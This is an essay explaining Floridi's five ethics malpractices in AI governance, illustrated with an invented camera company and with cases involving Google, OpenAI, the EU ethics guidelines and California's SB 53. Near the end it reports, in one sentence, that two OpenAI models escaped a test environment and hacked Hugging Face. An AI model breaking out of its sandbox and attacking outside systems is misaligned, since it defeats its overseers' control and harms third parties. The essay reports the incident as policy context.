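# Floridi's Five Risks of Being Unethical: Ethics Shopping, Bluewashing, Lobbying, Dumping and Shirking

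## What Floridi's 2019 paper argues

Ethics shopping, bluewashing, lobbying, dumping and shirking are five ways in which ethical principles for digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), can fail to change what organisations do. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, a nine-page editor's letter in *Philosophy & Technology*, Floridi (2019) brought the five together, defined them and proposed a remedy for each.

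Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute when he wrote the letter. He edits the journal that published the letter, and he later founded the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. He has published more than 300 works, according to Dartmouth's 2025 biographical page *Luciano Floridi*.

Floridi put the number of sets of AI principles at more than 70 in two years, based on two lists from April 2019. One came from AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Its launch notice, *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’*, describes a "flurry" of frameworks from governments, companies and civil society. The other was a blog post by the roboticist Alan Winfield, *An Updated Round Up of Ethical Principles of Robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019), which lists principles in date order, starting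 with Isaac Asimov's three laws of 1950, without critique.

More sets of AI principles were being issued when Floridi's letter appeared online on 23 May 2019. The OECD had announced the day before that 42 countries had agreed to a common set, and a Beijing research academy issued its own on 25 May. In *In the realm of paper tigers*, Haas and Gießler (2020) counted more than 160 documents in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* and found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten. The inventory now lists 167, but it has taken no new entries since April 2024 because AlgorithmWatch ran out of money and help to maintain it.

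Despite their number, the lists had much in common. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, found the same five themes in the European, OECD and Beijing documents: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, be fair, and be able to explain what the system does. They called this consensus fragile because it was not legally binding and any company or country could adopt different principles when that suited it. It also gave engineers little practical guidance. In a survey they cite, 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for handling ethical questions.

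So the debate was moving from which principles to adopt to how to apply them, and Floridi welcomed the move. His thesis is a warning that the five malpractices can undermine even good efforts to turn principles into practice. He had current debates in mind, and in a footnote he points to those over a human rights assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, the closure of Google's external advisory council on AI, and the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU Ethics Guidelines), which an expert group appointed by the European Commission had just published. He discloses there that he had sat on Google's council and still sat on the Commission's group, so he was writing partly as a participant.

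### The five malpractices

Take an invented company, Verrin, which sells face-recognition cameras to supermarkets and keeps every shopper's face on file for ten years.

Ethics shopping is picking, mixing or revising ethical principles to justify what one already does. Verrin's managers read a dozen published codes, take "security" from one and "innovation" from another, and skip every passage on privacy. They print the result as the Verrin Principles and keep the ten-year file.

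Ethics bluewashing is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. Verrin then does both. It advertises the cameras as "fair by design" though nobody has tested them for fairness, and it appoints an ethics board that meets twice a year and never sees the software.

When the national parliament takes up a bill on biometric data, Verrin's lobbyists hand out the Verrin Principles and argue that a law would be redundant. This is ethics lobbying, which means using ethics or self-regulation (rules that a company or industry writes for itself, with no outside enforcement) to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary law.

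Ethics dumping is doing research elsewhere that would be unacceptable at home, and importing its results. For example, Verrin trains its next model in a country without a data-protection law, using images of people's faces collected without their consent. It then sells the product in its home market, where collecting those images would have been illegal.

Ethics shirking means doing less of one's ethical duty in settings where one mistakenly expects a lower return from it. In its home country, where newspapers report such stories, Verrin's staff answer a complaint about a false match within a day. In a poorer market, they leave complaints unanswered for months because they wrongly think that looking after people there brings the company nothing.

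Floridi credits Josh Cowls, his co-author on earlier work about AI principles, with nicknaming the list the "ethics gerunds" and with dividing it into more "distractive" problems (shopping, bluewashing and lobbying) and more "destructive" ones (dumping and shirking). Floridi gives the division one sentence and doesn't explain it. A natural reading is that the destructive problems harm people more directly. Verrin's principles, ethics board and lobbyists draw attention away from the ten-year file, whereas the training abroad and the unanswered complaints hurt somebody directly. The difference is one of degree, because a campaign that holds off a privacy law for three years leaves shoppers exposed for that time, and Floridi himself thinks lobbying can do much damage in the short term.

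The definitions also differ in a second way that follows the same division, though Floridi does not remark on it. He includes a purpose in his definitions of shopping, bluewashing and lobbying, which are done to justify oneself, to look better and to hold off legislation, respectively. His definition of dumping mentions only exporting the research and importing the result. Shirking depends on a mistaken belief about the returns from ethical conduct. These differences affect what evidence is needed to apply the terms to a real company. To prove shopping, an accuser needs some evidence of what Verrin's managers intended. A record of where the training data came from, and of how the home country's rules would have treated it, could settle a charge of dumping. To prove shirking, the accuser would have to show both what the managers believed and that they were wrong, which is a lot to prove.

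Floridi cautions that the five are clusters more than individual risks, that there may be other clusters, and that he picked these because people had already encountered them or could foresee them. Overlap is therefore normal. For example, he describes moving research to an ethically less demanding country as a geographical variation of shopping, which would put Verrin's overseas training under two headings. The caveat also makes the list hard to refute, since misconduct that fits none of the five may belong to a sixth cluster.

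### The remedies and the Socratic claim

Floridi treats each malpractice in roughly the same way. He briefly defines it, explains why it is tempting, describes the harm it does, and proposes a strategy against it. Ethics shopping, for instance, is tempting because there are so many codes to choose from, and harmful because outsiders can no longer tell whether two companies follow the same principles. He follows this pattern less closely towards the end of the letter. For ethics shirking, he starts with the cause, which he identifies as unclear responsibility, and bases his remedy on it.

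| Malpractice | Remedy | Means that Floridi names |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Clear, shared and publicly accepted ethical standards | The EU Ethics Guidelines |
| Ethics bluewashing | Transparency and education | Public evidence for ethical claims; metrics of trustworthiness; in the longer term, certification |
| Ethics lobbying | Good law, effectively enforced; exposure of the lobbying | A code of conduct for the whole industry that separates lobbying from genuine self-regulation |
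| Ethics dumping | Equal attention to how research is done and to what people buy and use | Ethical conditions on public research money; certification of where a product comes from |
| Ethics shirking | Clear allocation of responsibility | An ethics of distributed responsibility that puts praise, blame and legal liability where they belong |

The remedies were at very different stages. The standard Floridi wanted against ethics shopping already existed, at least for the European Union, while the remedy for shirking was still a philosophical programme. Most also require action by someone other than the offender. Verrin could publish its test results itself, but it cannot enact the biometric law or set the conditions on public research grants. Floridi proposes certification against both bluewashing and dumping but leaves open who would run the scheme and pay for it.

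Floridi ends by explaining malpractice from what he calls a Socratic perspective (Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly). On this view, a malpractice is often a misjudged solution or a mistaken opportunity. Someone chooses a shortcut, a postponement or a quick fix without seeing that it leads to a worse problem, which gets harder to solve over time. Had Verrin's managers understood early on how much a leak of ten years of stored faces would harm them, they might have deleted the file and had nothing to justify. Floridi expects such understanding to reduce the five malpractices, though not eliminate them, insofar as they rest on misunderstanding. He concludes that the solution is often more and better information for everyone.

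Floridi hopes the letter will serve as a map, but it reports no empirical findings. He surveyed no companies, did not estimate how common any of the five risks is, and tested none of the remedies. His examples are short and some are hypothetical, including the face-recognition company that trains its algorithms abroad, on which Verrin's version is based. He argues that bluewashing is especially tempting in AI because the ethical issues are many and doing the right thing can be expensive. This reasoning from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how many companies bluewash.

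### How later writers used the list

Four years later, the letter became chapter 5 of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023), with the five risks in the same order. The chapter before it condenses the many lists of principles into five principles, and the chapter after it covers soft ethics, Floridi's name for what one ought to do beyond complying with acceptable law.

Some writers have adopted all five risks. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), a proposal for AI ethics in financial technology, takes them up along with Floridi's strategies against them. It also attributes all five to the excess of ethical codes, whereas Floridi blames the excess mainly for ethics shopping. Dumping, for example, doesn't depend on that excess, because a company can move its research abroad however many codes of AI ethics exist.

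More often, authors take up only some of the five risks. Morley and colleagues, writing in the same month as the letter, discussed shopping, bluewashing and shirking. They hoped that growing agreement on principles would make shopping rarer, but thought bluewashing and shirking would persist as long as developers lacked practical guidance.

The most developed application concerns ethics-based auditing. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) defines this as a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The auditor can examine the rationale behind a system's decisions, its source code or the effects of its outputs. A government body, an outside contractor or a special unit inside the company can do the audit, as long as it works independently of day-to-day management. The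 audit covers what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with existing regulation.

Jakob Mökander and Maria Axente connect auditing to the five malpractices in a companion article, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021), and pick shopping, bluewashing and lobbying as the three most relevant. They argue that an audit may counteract shopping because it obliges the organisation to state its principles clearly and publicly, which opens its practices to more scrutiny. It can reduce bluewashing if the auditor is independent and the results are public, since somebody has then checked the organisation's claims.

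They have no such answer to lobbying. They recommend voluntary auditing as an extra layer of governance only "insofar as the risk of ethics lobbying can be curtailed", and they admit that auditing is also vulnerable to lobbying. Large technology companies are keenly interested in developing the audit tools, and experience in other sectors suggests that an industry may use knowledge only it has to obtain weaker standards.

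The argument about bluewashing seems to me-free readers of both papers the stronger one.

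## Choosing convenient principles and overstating good conduct: shopping and bluewashing

### Where "ethics shopping" came from

The phrase "ethics shopping" is older than Floridi's letter and at first meant something different. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, used it in its March 2018 *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. The group feared that a patchwork of rules would lead companies to move the development and use of AI to regions with lower ethical standards. That is closer to what Floridi calls dumping, because the company is choosing a place rather than a set of principles.

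Later that year Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, borrowed the phrase and brought it nearer to Floridi's sense. Wagner argued that policy makers who could not or would not regulate were treating ethics as the easy option, and that a framework meant to go beyond the law could also become an excuse for ignoring it. One example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Another is the Commission's plan to base its AI guidelines on both the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Group's principles, which added sustainability and left out freedom of assembly. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for the Charter to apply to digital technology. Wagner saw the plan as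 part of the problem, but it led to the EU Ethics Guidelines, which Floridi treats as the remedy for shopping.

In Floridi's account, an ethics shopper chooses principles to fit its existing conduct, whereas an honest company would start from a public standard and change its conduct to meet it. Floridi adds that organisations publish their own declarations for fear of seeming left behind, and each declaration gives ethics shoppers more to choose from. Since outsiders cannot compare the results, companies have less reason to compete on ethics.

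Floridi himself points out that the codes have much in common. If they mostly agree, it's hard to see what a shopper gains by choosing between them. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six prominent documents, including the European Group's statement and the principles that AI researchers drew up at Asilomar in California. It reduced their 47 principles to five themes, which Morley and colleagues later found in the European, OECD and Beijing documents. Four are the standard principles of medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, requires accountability as well as explanation.

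Floridi replies that loose and repetitive wording still lets a company read a principle in the way that suits it. In the 2018 comparison by Floridi and his colleagues, for example, the "do good" heading includes both the Montreal Declaration, which refers to the well-being of all sentient creatures, and a code from the engineering association IEEE, which refers to human well-being. A company that sells AI systems to factory farms could sign the IEEE code far more comfortably than the Declaration. The reduction to five principles therefore shows agreement on headings, but an ethics shopper can still exploit differences in the text under them.

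### Two revisions

In a June 2018 post, Google published seven principles for AI and listed four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. The post followed months of protest inside the company over Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed a petition and dozens had resigned. The pledges did not rule out all military work, and Google said in the same post that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It also said it was willing to adapt its approach over time.

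Google dropped the four pledges in February 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it replaced them with a promise to use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post, *Responsible AI*, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 had published common frameworks, and that, in a global competition for leadership, democracies and like-minded companies should build AI that, among other things, supports national security. The post does not mention the dropped pledges. A year later, Google (2026) described the new text as reflecting its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks.

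None of these sources calls Google's revision of its principles ethics shopping, so whether it qualifies depends on the definition. Google plainly revised its principles, but it is harder to show that it did so to fit something it was already doing. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Sam Biddle, 2026) reports that Google announced its classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, fourteen months after the revision. According to the same article, Google also supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to weapons manufacturers under an earlier contract, Project Nimbus. If Nimbus already breached the 2018 pledges, dropping them would look like changing the principles to fit existing conduct. Google has denied that Nimbus is aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

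According to 王's (2026) summary of BBC reporting, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, the Pentagon contract allows any lawful government purpose except domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google's 2018 AI principles had ruled out weapons entirely. When the BBC asked about the criticism, Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles. The revised principles therefore help to justify work that would at least have been questionable under the old ones. Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's head, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". They have changed since 2018, though perhaps not since the 2025 revision.

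On this evidence, Google's revision allowed later conduct more than it excused earlier conduct. Floridi's definition could still apply, because he counts strategies among the behaviours that a company may want to justify. If Google had already decided by February 2025 to seek such contracts, the revision was ethics shopping. Finding out whether it had would require internal documents.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company tests models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The clause concerned a situation that might arise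 later, so there was no existing conduct to justify. But it made OpenAI's standard depend partly on what less careful competitors do, and it left OpenAI to judge whether the conditions were met.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise their principles, and a rule against doing so would prevent them from correcting early mistakes. Wagner offers six criteria for telling "thick" ethical frameworks from "thin" ones. These criteria can also be used to judge revisions, though he did not write them for that purpose.

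| Wagner's criterion | Google's announcement of February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders with a stake take part early and regularly | Names no outside group that took part in revising the principles |
| An independent body outside the company can oversee it | Mentions none; Google publishes its own annual report |
| The company explains openly why it took its decisions | Gives reasons for revising, but none for dropping the four pledges |
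| The list of standards is stable, and the company can justify its selection | Replaces a list that had lasted less than seven years |
| Ethics does not take the place of human rights | Promises consistency with human rights, but no longer lists applications that Google refuses |
| The company states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens if they conflict | Notes that its terms ban illegal use; silent on lawful requests that conflict with the principles |

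Google does badly here, but its 2018 text would not have done much better, since Google wrote it under pressure from its own staff and made no provision for outside oversight either. A poor result therefore suggests a weak process but doesn't prove ethics shopping. The third criterion distinguishes the two revisions best. OpenAI promised to announce when it loosened a requirement, whereas Google removed its best-known pledges without naming them.

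### Bluewashing and Google's ethics council

Bluewashing concerns appearances more than the choice of principles. Floridi lists four compatible goals for a company that engages in it: to distract people from what is going wrong, to hide conduct it ought to improve and leave it unchanged, to save money, and to gain some advantage such as goodwill. Bluewashing often costs a fraction of what solving the problem would.

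Blue is a placeholder, since no colour is associated with good conduct in digital technology. Floridi acknowledges that "bluewashing" already had another use. Critics of the UN Global Compact, in which companies pledge to follow United Nations principles, had used it for firms that improve their reputations by association with the UN. Other writers on AI mostly say "ethics washing", which Wagner credits to a talk by Chris Marsden in May 2018.

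Shopping makes bluewashing easier because a company can choose the principles that best fit its current practice, publicise them widely, and claim to be ethical without improving anything. Floridi thinks shopping combines more easily with bluewashing than with greenwashing. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that an AI company has considerable freedom to define fairness, whereas a polluter can't redefine a tonne of carbon dioxide.

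Floridi was a member of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 as a group of outside experts who would consider hard questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid, would have met four times a year and could only make recommendations. Employees and outsiders objected to the choice of members, in particular to the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google dissolved the council after nine days, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

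Floridi's letter came out seven weeks later. He lists advisory groups that may be "powerless or insufficiently critical" among the tools of bluewashing, but does not say whether they include his own council. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) call the council a good illustration of ethics washing through a symbolic ethics office, one that advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't. The council closed before it had done any work, so their judgement depends on its design. The design does suggest that the council would have had little influence, but it is weaker evidence of why Google set it up. Much of the protest was about who sat on the council, and many of the protesters would probably have objected more if the same members had been given real power.

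### How outsiders can check

Biddle and colleagues avoid the problem of motive by defining ethics washing through behaviour. A company does it when it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act sufficiently in line with that signal. To judge an ethics office, they borrow a theory of power from the study of organisations. An office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if the company cannot easily replace it, and if its work is central, so that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business. The ethics board at Verrin, the invented camera company, fails the last condition because it never sees the software and Verrin could abolish it without delaying production.

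They turn this into questions that a journalist or auditor could ask. Can the office refuse a project, and has it ever refused one? How large are its budget and staff compared with those of the development teams? Who can dismiss its members? Are former employees allowed to criticise the company? In their view, a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions in good faith. If it refuses, outsiders have reason to suspect washing, but they don't have proof.

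The inference from silence seems sound. Good answers are weaker evidence, because a company with a capable press office can supply them, so an investigator would also want to see budgets and refused projects. Power isn't enough either. The paper describes offices with real influence that are too small for the company they oversee, that managers bypass when deadlines are near, or that help to cover up misconduct.

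Another approach is to study what companies say about themselves. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted key terms, grouped related phrases by computer and read the passages that mention ethics. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the peak year, such words appeared seven times, compared with 687 for "safe" and "safety". Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text. The article with the most mentions announced the appointment of a compliance chief whose previous job title included the word.

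Wilfley and colleagues claim more than their counts support when they conclude that they found significant ethics washing. The counts show that OpenAI prefers the language of safety and risk, and the researchers make a reasonable case that this sidelines questions of justice. But ethics washing requires a gap between claims and conduct, and the study did not measure conduct. A company that rarely mentions ethics is also an odd example of one that exaggerates its ethics. Showing ethics washing would require checking OpenAI's safety claims against what it did.

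In 2023, 15 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government, and Apple joined them in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had made public by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

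The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of them got zero. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower one is possible, because with eleven companies at zero and none above 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 21%.

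A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

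Wang and colleagues do not accuse anyone of bluewashing, but Floridi's definition covers unsubstantiated claims as well as misleading ones. A company that takes credit for a promise without showing that it kept the promise is making at least an unsubstantiated claim. To call this bluewashing, one would also have to show that the company wanted to look better than it was.

The study also tests Floridi's remedy, public and evidence-based transparency. Some of the shortfall looks avoidable, because for each indicator on weight security at least one company had published enough to earn the point. But companies decide what to disclose, so a firm could raise its score by publishing more without changing its conduct. Wang and colleagues therefore want future commitments to state in advance what would count as fulfilling them, and to allow the public to verify the result. Without that verification,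 a bluewashing company could use its disclosures as publicity.

Suspicion can also go too far. According to Biddle and colleagues, many critics now argue that the whole discussion of AI ethics is little more than washing. In *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti had already warned that people who identify ethics with company boards and codes may take a board's failure as a reason to dismiss ethics itself. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that people who criticise AI can lose sight of their own part in the values and behaviour that AI systems reproduce. Bietti's point matters for anyone who uses Floridi's vocabulary, because the charge of bluewashing is itself an ethical judgement that depends on some view of how the company should have behaved.

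## Using ethics to hold off legislation: lobbying

Verrin's lobbying becomes ethics lobbying when the company uses the Verrin Principles as its argument against the biometric bill. If its lobbyists instead tell parliament that the bill will eliminate jobs, or that no camera maker can meet its technical requirements, they are lobbying in the ordinary way. Most corporate lobbying is like this and has nothing to do with ethics. Floridi's charge applies only if the law that the company holds off, or whose enforcement it weakens, is "good and necessary".

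Under that condition, a company that cites its own code against a badly drafted bill is not an ethics lobbyist, but nearly every company that opposes a bill thinks it is badly drafted. Anyone who accuses a company of ethics lobbying therefore has to defend the bill as well as show what the company was trying to do.

Floridi describes three ways this lobbying can do harm. The simplest is delay, which gives Verrin a few more years to keep its ten-year file. The second comes after a law has passed, when a company uses its ethics to get around stricter interpretations of the law. Suppose the law requires shoppers' consent, and the Verrin Principles state that a sign at the door is enough. If the regulator accepts this, Verrin complies with the law's wording while defeating its purpose. In the third, parliament passes a weaker law than it otherwise would have, perhaps by copying the ten-year limit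 from the Principles.

This kind of lobbying may be short-sighted if legislation tends to catch up. Floridi leaves that question open, because the damage in the meantime can be considerable either way. He also worries about the effect on honest companies. Once people suspect that companies use ethics codes to hold off legislation, they will disbelieve a competitor that truthfully says it deletes every face after a day, just as they disbelieve Verrin.

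### When self-regulation is legitimate

Floridi objects to that last effect because he values self-regulation. His reasons come from a distinction he drew a year earlier in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (Floridi, 2018). He uses "hard ethics" for the values and duties that people appeal to when they make, challenge or change laws. Lobbying for a good law can be hard ethics, and so can breaking a bad one, as Rosa Parks did when she kept her seat on the bus. Soft ethics starts only after compliance with the law, and Floridi specifies that its purpose is not to change or bypass existing rules. An ethics lobbyist ignores that limit by using a soft-ethics promise to answer the hard-ethics question of what the law should be.

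In the 2019 letter Floridi lists the situations in which self-regulation usefully complements the law:

- No legislation is available, as with experiments in augmented reality.
- Legislation exists but needs an ethical interpretation. His example is the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.
- Something is legal but better not done, such as automating a medical procedure with no human supervision.
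- Something is not required but better done, such as improving conditions for gig workers.

The first item is in tension with Floridi's earlier view. In 2018 he held that soft ethics suits places where the law is already decent, chiefly the EU, and that elsewhere people may first need hard ethics to change the law. A field with no law is also where a voluntary code is most useful to a lobbyist. The two positions are compatible if self-regulation in such a field is a stopgap. A practical test, which Floridi does not state, would be whether a company facing a reasonable bill lets the law take over from its code or cites the code against the bill.

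### The dispute over the EU Ethics Guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat with Floridi on the expert group that wrote the EU Ethics Guidelines, which Floridi proposes as the remedy for ethics shopping. Metzinger thought that industry had used the process of writing them to delay legislation.

Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for what Floridi calls lobbying. His March 2019 slides, available on the European Parliament's website, define it as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, postpone, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Floridi published a very similar definition two months later, but Metzinger's does not address whether the regulation is good.

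Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, which AlgorithmWatch published in English, is the fullest account of what happened. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", and instead uses "concerns" and "tensions" for what a company should weigh and document.

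Industry was well placed to win that argument. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies, three more came from lobbying associations, and four were specialists in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said the leading role was played by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of Digitaleurope, a trade body whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl played down the risks of AI and made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, so the public account comes from people who lost the argument, one of whom, Pachl, represents a rival interest group.

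Not every deletion came from industry. A passage on long-term risks, such as systems that develop consciousness or escape control, was cut to a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in. The text Floridi recommended as a benchmark was therefore one he had helped to shape, on a point where he and Metzinger were opponents.

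Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presents the opposing view. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains that the group had the job of writing guidelines for people who build and use AI, on top of their legal obligations, and the separate job of making recommendations to governments about policy and law. The group included practical detail in the guidelines to stop them from becoming an empty PR exercise. More than 500 people commented on the draft, and they were as divided over long-term risks as the group was. The final text also kept a section on "critical concerns" that covers covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons, so it still addressed the subjects of several red lines, but without prohibiting them.

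Metzinger's verdict on the guidelines was mixed. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes a passage in which he described their legal anchoring in European values as excellent. Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out, shared his disappointment.

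The guidelines probably held off legislation for a few months. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late, and that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. The tight deadline is as good an explanation for the pause as a deliberate plan to delay legislation. The same group published its advice on law in June 2019. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat on the group, summarised the advice in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, listing among the main points a ban on mass scoring of individuals and a call to define red lines. The digital-rights organisation Access Now welcomed both proposals, though it thought the recommendations put too much emphasis on getting AI adopted quickly.

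Some of the red lines later became law. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by police in public places and requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with a machine, but it exempts military systems. Floridi has credited the group, including its industry partners, with supplying the Act's ethical framework. If the deletions were meant to keep prohibitions out of European law, they mostly failed.

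The episode is evidence against Floridi's idea that an industry-wide code of conduct could expose ethics lobbying. In Brussels, Digitaleurope would have been the obvious body to run such a code.

### OpenAI's letter to California

In August 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced that it would sign the EU code, and it had a safety agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation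 (CAISI), which tests models for risks to national security. The letter does not mention SB 53 by name.

OpenAI (2025) gave its reasons publicly the next day. It said that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures, and that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. It argued that start-ups could not absorb the cost of complying as large firms could. It also said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to. Lehane's letter added that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need classified knowledge.

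The point about expertise is good, and duplicate paperwork protects nobody. But signing the Code of Practice, though voluntary, is a way of complying with the AI Act, which is binding in Europe. The CAISI agreement was purely voluntary. OpenAI could leave it, and CAISI is not a regulator. The proposal also rewarded companies for signing, whether or not they then kept their commitments, and California would have had no way to check. The public would also have received less information, since the bill required companies to publish their safety documents, whereas the Code calls for publication only where necessary.

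In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds called the letter an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage". None of these sources uses Floridi's term, but the letter fits most of his definition. OpenAI offered a voluntary safety commitment in place of a legal duty, and presented its record of signing such commitments as a reason to accept the offer. The definition also requires the legislation to be good and necessary. It remains open whether SB 53 met that condition, and OpenAI argued that much of the bill was redundant.

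Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). It requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework, a threshold that largely spares the start-ups in OpenAI's argument.

A year later OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the state to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. A month earlier, OpenAI had learned that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same month, in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI told Newsom that it strongly supported a bill to protect children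 who use companion chatbots. OpenAI was therefore not simply trying to avoid legislation.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also be a "moat", because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance if the law came to cover them. He thought the safeguards might still be needed. Floridi's definition doesn't really cover this, because it concerns companies that hold off good law. But his third route, getting a law friendlier to the lobbyist than one would expect, can also involve asking for more regulation.

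### Has the law caught up?

By 2021 Floridi had concluded that self-regulation "did not work" and that law should replace it as soon as possible. He thought it had been worth trying, and recalled meetings in Brussels where managers, officials and technical experts all supported it. He had served on Google's 2014 advisory council on the "right to be forgotten", which he thought had achieved something, and on its failed 2019 AI council. He considered the era of self-regulation over, partly because legislation had caught up with the digital industry or soon would, but he still saw a role for soft ethics where the law is absent, unclear or less demanding than it might be.

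That was optimistic for AI. The AI Act's central duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, and were due to begin applying on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. The earlier deadline is more than eight and a half years after the EU Ethics Guidelines.

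The Commission's AI Office was still set to take up its full enforcement role under the Act on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and the Omnibus widened that role. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans start on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

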